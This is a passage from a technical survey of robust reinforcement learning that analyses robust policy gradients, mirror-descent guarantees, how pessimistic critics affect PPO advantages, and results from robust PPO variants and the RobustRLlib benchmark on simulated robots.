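Let $P_\pi$ be the worst-case model for a policy $\pi$, and let $d_{P_\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$ in that model. For sets that are rectangular by state and action, the gradient of the robust return is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\sum_s d_{P_\pi}(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi_{\text{rob}}(s,a).$$

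Li, Lan and Zhao derive this gradient for tabular policies in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022). Hafsi and colleagues derive a finite-horizon version for Wasserstein uncertainty sets and policies with any smooth parametrisation. The ordinary policy gradient has the same form but uses action values and visits under the nominal model.

The formula contains no derivative of $P_\pi$, even though the worst-case model changes with the policy. Because $P_\pi$ already minimises the return over the set, the shift in $P_\pi$ caused by a small policy change has no first-order effect on the return. We can therefore hold the model fixed while differentiating.

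This helps locate an error in an earlier heuristic, in which Russel and Petrik (2020) put robust values into the ordinary policy gradient. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection that such updates are not gradients of the robust value, because they don't account for how the worst-case model depends on the policy. The conclusion is right, but when the worst-case model is unique, the update's only error is the weight it gives to each state.

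If several models tie for the worst, the gradient of the robust value may not exist. Suppose one model sends the agent to state A and another sends it to state B, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of going left in both states. Going left earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right earns the reverse. The values of A and B are then $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and the robust value is the smaller of the two, which is highest at $\theta=0.5$. At that point both models are worst cases, but one gives a gradient of $+1$ and the other $-1$, and following either gradient leads away from the optimum. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient is well defined for almost all tabular policies, but the best policy can be one of the exceptions.

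### When the wrong visits matter

Sampling states from the nominal process does little harm if every state has its own policy parameters. Each state's part of the gradient then has the right direction but the wrong magnitude, unless the nominal process never reaches that state.

When states share policy parameters, the choice of state weights can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose one parameter sets the probability of a cautious action in every state. Caution lowers the robust action value by 1 on dry floor and raises it by 4 on wet floor. If 10% of visits under the nominal model are on wet floor, the gradient is proportional to $-0.9\cdot1+0.1\cdot4=-0.5$, and the update makes the policy less cautious. If the share is 30% under the worst-case model, the correct gradient is proportional to $-0.7\cdot1+0.3\cdot4=+0.5$, and the policy should become more cautious.

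The size of the mismatch depends on the radius and the planning horizon. If nature can change each next-state distribution by at most $\sigma$ in total variation, a nominal and a worst-case run can stay together for $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\sigma)^t$. The share of discounted visits that falls on any group of states therefore differs between the two models by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\sigma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma}.$$

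At $\gamma=0.99$, this is 9 percentage points for a radius of 0.001, 50 points for 0.01 and 91 points for 0.1. So nominal rollouts are a good substitute when the radius is well below $1-\gamma$, or when the robust advantages favour the same parameter change in most states.

Reweighting the nominal rollouts is possible in principle but very noisy. In the earlier Kullback–Leibler example, the worst case raises the probability of the bad state from 0.2 to 0.38, so a path with ten bad outcomes needs a weight of about 600. Reweighting also cannot produce states that the nominal model never reaches. Sampling from the worst-case model would solve both problems, but Li and colleagues object that their goal is to train in a fixed nominal environment without ever deploying the policy in its worst case. This objection matters for a physical robot but much less for a simulator.

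Contamination sets are easier, because their worst-case model only adds jumps to the lowest-valued state, with probability $\sigma$ per step. The discounted state visits under this model equal those of nominal runs from the usual start with discount factor $\gamma(1-\sigma)$, plus $\gamma\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ times those of nominal runs from the lowest-valued state with the same discount factor. A simulator that can start episodes in that state is therefore enough to estimate these visits. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the runs from the lowest-valued state have 9.9 times the weight of those from the usual start.

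Hafsi and colleagues avoid worst-case rollouts by training a second network to predict the gradient of each state's value with respect to the policy parameters. The algorithm uses the Wasserstein dual to move the next states to their worst-case positions, then trains the network to match the current step's contribution plus the predicted gradient at those positions. The policy update then needs only the network's predictions at the initial states. The drawback is that the network has one output per policy parameter, so a policy with 10,000 weights requires 10,000 outputs.

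In two small problems, the full method disagreed with exact robust dynamic programming on at most 7% of time-state pairs. Without the predicted gradient at the next states, it disagreed on 62% to 86%. But that variant ignores the policy's effect on all later steps, so the comparison does not measure the harm from nominal visits.

### What is proved for tables

Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first robust policy gradient method with a guarantee of global optimality. They studied contamination sets and replaced the non-differentiable objective with a smooth approximation.

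Robust policy mirror descent, the method of Li and colleagues, does not need the visits at all. It updates each state separately:

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_p\Big\{\eta_k\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{\pi_k}_{\text{rob}}(s,a)-D\big(p,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size and $D$ penalises distance from the old policy. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the update multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta_kQ_{\text{rob}}}$ and rescales. For two equally likely actions with robust values of 1 and 0.5, a step size of 1 raises the probability of the better action to 62%, and a step size of 10 raises it to 99.3%.

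No update lowers the robust value of any state. To prove this, Li and colleagues bound the gain from below by the improvement in each state, weighted by how often the new policy visits that state in its own worst-case model. Every term is non-negative, so the bound holds without knowing the weights. In a non-robust problem the bound would be an equality, but here it can miss a real gain. Suppose nature can send the agent to state A or B, and the current policy acts badly in A, so nature chooses A. Once the policy acts well in A, nature switches to B. The robust value rises because the policy improved in A, but the new policy never visits A in its own worst case. The convergence proof therefore uses the optimal policy's visits in the current policy's worst-case model, where A still appears.

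With growing step sizes, each iteration multiplies the bound on the error by $1-(1-\gamma)/M$, where $M$ measures how much more often the optimal policy visits some state, under some model, than the starting distribution draws it. The step sizes have to grow very fast. For a uniform starting distribution, the paper's safe choice multiplies them by at least $S/(1-\gamma)$ per iteration, where $S$ is the number of states. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 10,000. The update then almost always picks the best action outright, which makes the method close to robust policy iteration. A constant step size also works, but converges more slowly.

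Critic errors keep the guaranteed bound on the gap from shrinking to zero: if the expected largest error over all states and actions is $e$, the bound is still $4Me/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=1$, this is $40{,}000e$. With costs between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $e$ is below 0.0025.

Li and colleagues also learn the critic from a nominal trajectory. Their sample bound for this step grows with the cube of $1/\nu_{\min}$, where $\nu_{\min}$ is the fraction of visits that go to the least-visited state-action pair. As the policy approaches determinism, $\nu_{\min}$ goes to zero, so the bound goes to infinity.

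The Wasserstein method of Hafsi and colleagues has an exact version for finite problems. At each step it finds all combinations of transition distributions that are nearly worst-case and looks for a direction that improves the return under every one of them. This deals with ties such as the one at $\theta=0.5$. The proof guarantees only a stationary point, from which no small change improves the robust return, and ties can make each step require a lot of computation. Their coin-toss game has 330 combinations of time, state and action, so if two distributions tied at each, there would be $2^{330}$ models to consider.

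Ma and colleagues study constrained problems, in which a policy must also keep a quantity such as its worst-case damage below a limit. Their method uses robust action values to improve whichever quantity currently violates its limit. Their guarantee includes an error term proportional to the largest total variation distance $c$ between any two models in the set. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term because the proof mishandled negative advantages, a mistake that came to light in open peer review.

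*Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) combines a mirror-descent update with a bonus for rarely tried actions, for the case where the agent must explore the nominal environment itself. Dong, Wang and colleagues state that the total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows only as $\sqrt K$ if every nominal transition probability is positive, but Lu and colleagues found their proof to be flawed.

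| Method | Sets | Stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed policy gradient (Wang and Zou) | Contamination | Within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after order $\epsilon^{-3}$ steps |
| Mirror descent, growing steps (Li and colleagues) | Any compact set rectangular by state and action | Order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, or $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples |
| Mirror descent, large constant step (Li and colleagues) | The same | Order $\epsilon^{-1}$ steps |
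| Exact ascent (Hafsi and colleagues) | Wasserstein, finite horizon | Stationary to accuracy $\zeta$ after order $\zeta^{-2}$ steps |
| Constrained method (Ma and colleagues) | Sets with an accurate robust critic | Order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps, plus an error of order $c$ |
| Online method (Dong and colleagues) | L1 | Shortfall of order $SH^2\sqrt{AK}$ for $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, but the proof is flawed |

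### What is lost with neural networks

The mirror-descent guarantee assumes that the critic's largest error is small, but training a network minimises the average error on the data. An error of 1 in a state that makes up 0.01% of the data adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, and nature may well choose that state. As the previous section showed, the critic may also diverge or converge to wrong values.

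The actor also loses its guarantee under function approximation. Mirror descent never lowers the robust value because it updates the policy separately in each state and makes it worse in none. A network with shared weights may improve the policy in common states while making it worse in rare ones. Whether the robust value rises then depends on how often the policy visits each state under the worst-case model, but PPO samples states from the nominal model.

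Wang and Zou's actor-critic version works with any differentiable policy and critic, but their proof of global optimality covers only the tabular case. Hafsi and colleagues do not prove that their neural-network version converges, because a proof would have to control how errors in the critic, the dual variable and the samples interact. No theorem described here covers PPO with a robust neural critic.

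### How a pessimistic critic gives optimistic advantages

The advantage subtracts the critic's value of the current state, so lowering that value raises the advantage. Suppose a critic has three heads, which estimate the value of a state as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the episode then returns 0.5. The advantage is 0 if the baseline is the mean of the heads, but $+0.3$ if it is the minimum, in which case PPO reinforces an average outcome as if it were a good one.

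How much this bias affects the policy depends on $\lambda$, which controls the balance between observed rewards and the critic's estimates. Let $b(s)$ be the amount by which the critic undervalues state $s$.

At $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the full return minus the critic's value, so it is too high by $b(s)$. This error is the same for every action in the state. Because the action probabilities sum to one, it adds noise to the ordinary policy gradient but does not change its expected direction. A robust critic alone therefore cannot make the policy robust at $\lambda=1$, however accurate it is.

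At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, and its error is $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$. If all values are too low by 0.3 and $\gamma=0.99$, the errors nearly cancel and the advantage is too high by only 0.003. But on the last step of an episode, the next value is exactly zero, so the advantage is too high by the full 0.3. If the heads disagree only about the next state, the advantage is about 0.3 too low. This discourages the action that led there, which is the intended effect of a pessimistic critic. At the common setting $\lambda=0.95$, the next state's value has a weight of only about 5%, although the values of all states after $s$ together have a weight of 83%.

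The cancellation at $\lambda=1$ also requires enough samples of each action in each state. In language-model training, most states occur only once in a batch, so a low baseline reinforces whatever the model happened to write.

PPO's clipping can keep errors in the baseline from cancelling, even with unlimited samples. Suppose a rare action with probability 0.1 returns 1.5 and a common one returns 0.5, so the state is worth 0.6. With the correct baseline, the advantages are $+0.9$ and $-0.1$. Clipping removes the incentive to raise the rare action's probability beyond 0.12, but the common action's negative advantage keeps lowering that action's probability until it has fallen by 20%, to 0.72, which leaves the rare action at 0.28. With a baseline of 0.3, the advantages are $+1.2$ and $+0.2$. Because the common action's advantage is now positive, the update favors raising its probability too,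 which holds the rare action at 0.12.

Most implementations normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes any shift shared by the whole batch, including the one in the last example if the batch contains only that state, but not shifts that differ between states. For example, suppose two equally common states each have a better and a worse action, with true advantages of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. The critic is correct in the first state and 0.3 too low in the second.

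| State and action | Correct advantage | With the low critic | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state, better action | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| First state, worse action | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Second state, better action | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.25 |
| Second state, worse action | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.05 |

PPO now lowers the probability of the better action in states where the critic is right and raises the probability of the worse action in states where it is wrong. The shift also increases the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.18. After dividing by the standard deviation, the gap between the two actions in a state is 1.1 instead of 2, so the useful part of the signal shrinks by almost half.

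PPO can still move towards the wrong action when the critic's robust values are correct, because the next state in the advantage comes from the nominal model. In the earlier example, again ignoring rewards and discounting, the risky action has a nominal value of 6.8 and a chi-square worst case of 5.59, while the safe action is always worth 6. A policy that chooses evenly between them has a robust value of 5.80, so the robust advantages are $-0.20$ for the risky action and $+0.20$ for the safe one. If the advantages are computed from sampled nominal transitions, they average $+1.00$ and $+0.20$ instead, and after normalisation PPO moves towards the risky action. To avoid this, the advantage must use the worst-case next value, and the baseline must be the policy's average of those robust action values.

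### Where robustness can enter PPO

Designs that share the name "robust PPO" guard against different worst cases.

| What changes | How training changes | Worst case it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Critic target | The critic learns robust values from nominal rollouts | The worst transition model at each step, so far as the advantages pass it on |
| Sampled transitions | The simulator draws next states from a worse distribution | The worst transition model, including the states it leads to |
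| Trained adversary | A second policy applies forces or alters the dynamics | The worst disturbance that the adversary has learned to produce |
| Randomised simulator | Each episode draws new masses, friction or delays | None, because it optimises an average over the chosen range |
| Reward | Training lowers uncertain rewards or penalises concentrated visits | The worst reward function, with unchanged transitions |

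Critic heads differ because of limited data and different initial weights, so taking the minimum over several of them is not the same as computing a robust critic target, though the two look similar. Heads trained on the same wrong simulator can all give the same wrong value.

A simple way to change the sampled transitions is to draw two next states and keep the one with the lower value. With the usual values of 10, 6 and 0, this raises the probability of the bad state from 0.2 to 0.36 and lowers the expected value from 6.8 to 4.84. Since the rollout continues from the chosen state, the method also corrects some of the mismatch in state visits. It has no effect in a deterministic simulator, because both draws are identical.

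A trained adversary also changes which states the policy visits, and it needs no formula for the worst case. However, its disturbances are only as bad as its training makes them, so a policy that performs well against a weak adversary has no guarantee against a stronger one. An adversary that chooses a new disturbance at every step resembles a rectangular uncertainty set. A randomised simulator usually keeps the same friction for a whole episode, which preserves the link between states, but rare bad settings have little influence on the policy. Training only on the worst tenth of the draws would bring the objective closer to a worst case.

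Corrupted training data are a separate problem. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) considers an adversary who can arbitrarily alter the rewards and transitions in a fraction of the training episodes. Its variant of the natural policy gradient has a guarantee when the value function is linear, and does not require the fraction as an input. The goal is to learn a good policy despite the corruption, and that policy need not be robust to changes in the environment.

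All these designs use PPO's clipping, but it does not represent an uncertainty set. Clipping discourages large policy steps, which limits the damage from a few bad advantage estimates. It serves a similar purpose to the distance penalty in mirror descent but lacks the guarantee. It does not change the states in the rollouts, the transitions used to estimate the advantages, or the signs of those advantages. If a biased critic assigns a positive advantage to the same harmful action on every batch, and each update multiplies that action's probability by 1.2, the probability grows from 1% to 55% in 22 updates.

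## Robust PPO in simulated control and robotics

In most experiments on robust PPO, researchers train a policy in a simulator, freeze it, change a physical parameter such as a mass or a joint's stiffness, and compare the policy's return with that of ordinary PPO. A robust policy's return should fall less than ordinary PPO's as the change grows. Many of the tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), a two-legged robot (Walker2d) and a running robot with a front and a back leg (HalfCheetah).

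### Two uncertainty sets for large state spaces

Robust natural actor-critic matches the theory most closely, using a robust Bellman target in both the critic and the advantages. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the usual uncertainty sets require either a dual variable for every state and action or a minimum over all states, so they define two new sets whose worst case is easy to estimate from nominal samples.

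The double-sampling set starts from $m$ next states drawn from the nominal model. Nature may reweight these samples, but the weights must stay within a distance $\delta$ of equal weights. With two samples, the target is

$$r+\gamma\Big[\tfrac12\big(V(s'_1)+V(s'_2)\big)-\delta\,\big|V(s'_1)-V(s'_2)\big|\Big],$$

which means that nature picks the worse sample with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. In the earlier example with next values of 10, 6 and 0 and a nominal mean of 6.8, two samples differ by 3.92 on average. A radius of 1/6 therefore gives a robust value of 6.15. A radius of 1/2 always keeps the worse sample, which gives 4.84, as in the previous section.

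This construction avoids the plug-in bias. Each sampled target is unbiased because the set's worst case is defined as the average over small samples. The set also preserves completeness when the nominal rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, since the robust update of any value function is then linear in those features too. In a deterministic simulator, however, the penalty is zero.

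The second set uses an integral probability metric, which measures how far two distributions disagree about the averages of some chosen functions. Zhou and colleagues choose the linear functions of the critic's own features. A distribution belongs to the set if its average feature vector lies within $\delta$ of the nominal one. For a linear critic with weights $w$, the worst-case next value is then

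$$\mathbb E_{p^0}[V_w(s')]-\delta\,\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert,$$

where $w_{2:d}$ leaves out the weight on the constant feature. The formula treats negative probabilities as admissible, which causes no error if every next state has positive nominal probability and $\delta$ is small. Only one sampled next state is necessary, and the penalty does not vanish in a deterministic simulator.

Because the penalty is the same for every state and action, the robust advantages equal the ordinary ones, and the actor receives the same signal as it would without robustness. The paper does not discuss this consequence. It follows because subtracting $\gamma\delta\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere from a policy's ordinary linear value function changes only the weight on the constant feature, so the result solves the robust equation. An exception is a task in which a fall ends the episode. The penalty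 then acts as a small negative reward for each further step, which slightly favours falling early.

### What the guarantee covers

The theoretical version of the algorithm alternates between updating a linear critic and taking a natural policy gradient step, which limits the change in action probabilities. Both updates use trajectories from the nominal model. Zhou and colleagues bound the gap to the best robust policy by three terms: an optimisation error that shrinks with the number of iterations, a sampling error, and an approximation error that remains because the features cannot represent every value function or policy.

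With step sizes that grow geometrically, the optimisation error shrinks exponentially, and reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ beyond the approximation error takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. This rises to $1/\epsilon^3$ with a constant step size and $1/\epsilon^4$ for general policy classes. Zhou and colleagues believed this was the first policy-based method for robust reinforcement learning with function approximation to have such a guarantee.

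Two-sample double sampling can raise the probability of a transition by at most a factor of $1+2\delta$, so Tamar and colleagues' condition for the critic to converge holds if $\delta<(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this limit is about 0.005. Zhou and colleagues used a radius of 1/6 in their experiments, which is 33 times larger and would meet the condition only for a discount factor below 0.75. The critic may converge anyway, but the theorem does not cover their setting.

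### Robust natural actor-critic on simulated robots

The practical version, RNAC-PPO, uses neural networks and PPO's clipped policy step. It trains the critic on the robust one-step target and estimates the advantage as that target minus the critic's value of the current state. This is generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda=0$, so the penalty directly enters the advantage used to update the actor.

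Zhou and colleagues trained RNAC-PPO and PPO for three million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with the same implementation refinements for both and 30 random seeds per curve. They then tested the policies after raising the stiffness of leg or foot joints from 0 to as much as 50, or cutting the range of HalfCheetah's back motors to as little as 30% of normal. With the double-sampling uncertainty set, RNAC-PPO scored slightly below PPO in the unchanged simulator but lost reward much more slowly as the changes grew. With the metric-based set, RNAC-PPO matched or sometimes beat PPO in the unchanged simulator and again degraded more slowly. Tests that changed joint damping or altered other joints showed the same pattern.

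Thirty seeds is a large number for this field, and the pattern is consistent, but the worst-case calculation may not have produced it. MuJoCo is deterministic, so Zhou and colleagues added uniform noise of at most 0.005 to the motor commands, which range from $-1$ to 1 on Hopper, so that double sampling could give two different next states. These states can differ only slightly, so the penalty for their difference is probably small most of the time. Reweighting this noise also cannot reproduce the effect of a stiff joint, so the test environments lie outside the uncertainty set and the robust value gives no lower bound for them.

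The improvement from the metric-based version is even harder to explain. Its radius was $10^{-5}$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ would lower the values by about 0.1, almost equally in all states, if the critic's weight vector had a length of 100. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty regularises the network, which improves training. But in their published algorithm, the penalty is computed from the previous critic's weights and enters the target as a constant, so it has no gradient with respect to the weights being fitted. The measured improvement may be real, but it needs an explanation other than a worst case over transition models.

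The choice of baselines also matters. On HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic earned a reward of more than 14,000, while the PPO-based methods earned less than 3,000, so a soft actor-critic policy could lose three quarters of its reward and still beat an undisturbed PPO policy. Zhou and colleagues compared soft actor-critic's robustness only on Hopper, where it lost reward faster than RNAC-PPO under stiffer joints and about equally fast under altered gravity.

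The "soft-robust" PPO, which trains on a weighted mixture of models, had little chance to learn about large changes. It spent 85% of its training in the nominal model and 5% in each of three mildly altered ones: one with a joint stiffness of 5, one with gravity about 3% lower, and one with motor ranges 5% smaller. The tests went up to a stiffness of 50. It was still fairly robust to stiff joints, but it scored lower in the nominal model.

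### The TurtleBot test

The same paper also uses a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that has to steer to a target up to two metres away. It drives at a constant 15 centimetres per second, and the policy sets only the turning rate, through an action between $-2$ and 2. Training took place in the Gazebo simulator, with random steering noise between $-0.5$ and 0.5 for the double-sampling policy and no noise for the metric-based policy. In the test, noise between 1 and 1.5 constantly pushed the steering to one side.

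| Method | Reached the target, noisy training | Reached the target, noise-free training |
|---|---|---|
| RNAC-PPO | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with action noise | 67.5% | 13% |
| PPO with randomised dynamics | 9% | 2% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% |

These are the largest differences in the paper. The plotted paths come from Gazebo and a video shows the physical robot, but it is unclear from the description whether the percentages were measured in simulation or on the robot. The description also omits the number of trials and the ranges used for the randomised baselines. Training in a simulator that varied the steering bias would be the natural baseline, because a constant push to one side is easy to include in training. As with the stiff joints, no reweighting of noise between $-0.5$ and 0.5 can produce noise between 1 and 1.5, so the double-sampling policy succeeded outside the set it had trained on.

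### Worst-case targets for observations and safety costs

Worst-case-aware PPO, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, also changes what a critic learns, but guards against altered observations. If an attacker can shift the policy's input slightly, the policy may be tricked into any action from some set $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)$. An additional critic learns the value of the worst such trick at every later step, with the target

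$$r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a').$$

Training then raises this worst-case value together with the ordinary one. The worst case is a minimum over the agent's own next actions, and the next state still comes from the nominal model. The method therefore needs no trained attacker, but its worst case does not cover a heavier robot or a slippery floor.

RAMU (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) is closer to a robust Bellman operator for transitions. It creates several altered versions of the next state and combines their values with a risk measure, a weighted average that gives bad outcomes more weight. It treats safety costs the same way, with more weight on high costs. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAMU to PPO for a benchmark of robust methods, using five altered next states and a standard set of risk weights called the Wang transform. At the benchmark's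 setting, this transform gives the worst of five equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.46 and the best 0.06, instead of 0.2 each.

RAMU also works in a deterministic simulator because its altered states are synthetic. The adaptation changes PPO's value targets and uses $\lambda=0.95$ on both benchmark tasks. As the previous section explained, a pessimistic critic has only a limited and sometimes misleading effect on the policy unless the advantages also use the worst-case next value.

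### Resampling towards the worst model

*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) presents EWoK, short for "estimating the worst kernel", which changes the simulator's transitions and keeps the learning algorithm the same. EWoK draws $N$ candidate next states from the nominal simulator and continues from one of them, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-V(s')/\kappa}$. A smaller $\kappa$ makes low-value next states more likely.

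These are the weights of the Kullback–Leibler worst case. With unlimited candidates and $\kappa=9.25$, the worst-case value in the earlier example is 5.01, the same as with a radius of 0.1. With two candidates, the expected value is 6.07, so a small $N$ makes the adversary much milder. A constant $\kappa$ also makes the effective radius vary between states and actions. But the agent does visit the states that bad transitions lead to, which corrects the mismatch in visits that robust critics do not correct.

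Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact values, repeatedly estimating the worst model converges at the usual rate $\gamma^n$. They tested PPO only on the pole-balancing task, with random noise added to the state, and varied the noise, the cart's mass, the pole's mass and length, and gravity. Their EWoK policy did better than plain PPO once these departed from their nominal values, and also did better than domain randomisation.

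The comparison with randomisation is notable because each randomised policy had trained on variations of the same parameter that the test changed, while a single EWoK policy was used in all the tests. It provides little evidence about PPO on harder problems, because the three walker tasks used the off-policy algorithms soft actor-critic and TD3. EWoK generally improved robustness on those tasks too, but on the running task its reward was lower in the unchanged simulator.

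Lowering $\kappa$ made the walker policies more robust, but increasing $N$ did not always help. The simulator has to produce several next states from the same state and action, which is easy in MuJoCo and impossible on a physical robot. The transitions also have to be random, so Wang and colleagues added noise to the actions in the walker tasks. They chose the actions because noise in the state could produce physically impossible poses.

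### Adversaries and randomised simulators

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, trains a second policy, the adversary, to apply limited forces to the robot. The two policies train in turn, the main policy to raise the return and the adversary to lower it. Unlike resampling, these forces can move a deterministic simulator into states it would never otherwise reach.

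The main difficulty in adversarial training is that the robot's policy and the adversary's policy keep changing in response to each other. If the robot learns to lean into a push from the left, the adversary can switch to the right, and the robot may have to change its stance again. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, cite earlier work showing that such instability occurs even in simple linear control problems. Their method averages over several critics for both players, allowing optimistic estimates early in training and becoming more conservative later. They report better returns and stability than earlier adversarial methods on MuJoCo tasks. The method builds on soft actor-critic, so the results confirm a weakness of adversarial training but don't show how well the remedy works in PPO.

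An adversary can also corrupt the policy's observations. ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, alternates between training a PPO policy and training a second agent that alters the policy's observations within fixed limits. A variant, ATLA-SA, penalises the policy if its action probabilities change sharply between similar observations. It also gives the policy a memory of 100 steps so that it can detect a persistent disturbance.

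Domain randomisation is an important baseline because it has no adversary and needs only a range for each parameter. Its results depend heavily on whether those ranges cover the changes made at test time.

"Robust" can also refer to training rather than to changed environments. *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2022) presents a variant of PPO that adds a uniform random number, usually between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, to the mean of the action distribution when computing the policy update. This keeps the policy more random, which maintains exploration. Over ten seeds on 12 control tasks, its average normalised return was more than three times that of PPO. The method has no uncertainty set or robust value, and the comparison measured learning on each task without testing changes in the dynamics.

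### Robust policies with safety constraints

A robot often has to keep a cost, such as strain on its joints, below a limit while it earns reward. In the robust version of this problem, the cost must stay below the limit under every model in the uncertainty set. PPO-Lagrangian, a common non-robust method, adds the cost to the objective as a penalty whose weight rises while the policy violates the limit.

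*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) extends this idea to an adversary over transition models. Mirror descent updates the policy to improve the weighted objective, while the adversary changes the transition model within the uncertainty set to worsen it. The paper's practical method achieved significantly better penalised returns than robust constrained variants of PPO-Lagrangian, both on average and in the worst case.

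This is a stronger comparison than one with ordinary PPO, since the baselines also train for robustness. But the test models came from the uncertainty set, so the result shows that the method solves its training problem better without showing whether it copes with unforeseen changes. The finite-sample theorem is also narrow. It assumes exact adversary updates, and its formula for the permitted radius, ignoring an unknown constant, gives less than $10^{-8}$ at $\gamma=0.99$ with a single constraint.

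Researchers disagree about whether a weighted objective is adequate. Bossens and Nitanda assume that each model has a policy that satisfies all limits with some slack, and infer that optimising the weighted objective solves the constrained problem without loss. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that this inference can fail in robust problems, because the worst model depends on the policy. The worst model for the reward may also differ from the worst model for the safety cost.

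Ganguly and colleagues instead minimise whichever is larger, the main cost divided by a large constant or the worst violation of any limit. Training therefore reduces the violation whenever the policy breaks a limit, and otherwise reduces the main cost. On four problems with finite state spaces, an earlier method that relies on binary search took about two to six times as long. In a pole-balancing test with neural networks and an integral-probability-metric set, theirs was the only method that respected the limit, and it also earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO, another constrained algorithm. These results support their handling of constraints, but a single small control task cannot show how the method would compare with robust PPO on a complex robot.

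### RobustRLlib: one benchmark for many methods

These studies use different tasks, perturbations and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues reimplemented 17 robust methods and six standard ones in a common library, which they released in October 2026. They tested the methods in 273 perturbation configurations, such as Hopper with gravity reduced by 20%.

The main comparison covers 14 robust and all six standard methods in 220 configurations, half for online methods and half for methods that learn from fixed datasets. The tasks include walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Each method was trained with five seeds, and each policy ran for 20 episodes per configuration. Scores are usually scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert or other reference policy gets 100. On Hopper, a ten-point difference in score corresponds to a difference of about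 325 in return.

Chen and colleagues divided the perturbations into four levels, which on the three walking tasks change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Both robust and standard methods scored lower as the changes grew. The robust methods did better on average at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

Part of this lead comes from the underlying algorithms. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and some robust methods build on a particularly strong standard method. A second analysis compares each method with its base algorithm, where one is available.

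| Family of methods | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard method (95% interval) | Methods with a matched base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule or inputs | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) | 3 |
| Online, changed environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) | 1 |
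| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) | 1 |
| Offline, generative model of the dynamics | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) | 3 |

The generative methods gained 9.8 points over the average standard method but only 2.5 over their own base, and the interval for the 2.5-point gain includes zero. Online methods kept more of their advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may contain too little experience of the tested changes.

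Even the matched gains may not come from the robustness mechanism alone. PPO trained for two million steps and ATLA for about five million, a difference Chen and colleagues kept because the original ATLA comparison had it. The extra training may explain some of the gain, and so may the memory in ATLA-SA. Two of the three methods behind the 5.5-point figure are ATLA variants.

Tuning was also uneven. PPO used one learning rate for all six online tasks, while the learning rates for ATLA and the strength and schedule of the force adversary varied by task. In the reaching task, randomised soft actor-critic had a higher learning rate and a lower discount factor than the standard version, and either change could explain its advantage there.

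This randomised method's training range also overlaps with the tests. On the walking tasks, training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%. The mildest test level changed them by exactly 10%, and the other levels were outside the training range. A strong score at the mildest level therefore shows that the policy learned its training conditions, and only the higher levels test whether it works outside them.

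### Claimed targets and combined changes

A separate set of 44 configurations tests changes to observations, actions, dynamics and delays individually. The kind of change a method is meant to address did not reliably predict where it performed best. Randomised soft actor-critic targets dynamics and performed best there, but it also performed best with delayed actions. ATLA-SA targets observations and performed best for both observations and actions.

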